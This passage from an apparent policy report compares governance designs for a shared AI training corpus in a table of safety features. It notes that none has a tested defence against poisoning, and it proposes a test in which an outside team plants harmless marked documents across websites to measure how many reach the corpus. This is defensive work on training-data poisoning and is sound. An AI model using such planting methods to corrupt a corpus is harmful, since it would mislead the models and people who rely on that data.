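| Safety: leaving out hazardous material | Tested | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Tested for images |
| Safety: shaping a model's conduct | Proposed | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
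| Safety: preventing poisoning | Proposed | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Proposed |

The members' consortium has the most features with real precedents, but these come from different organisations, such as HathiTrust, which has never had to filter hazardous web text, and the Internet Watch Foundation, which has never had to run a corpus. No design has a tested defence against poisoning. A steward could cheaply begin testing a defence by asking an outside team to submit harmless marked documents through many websites, then counting how many reached the finished corpus.
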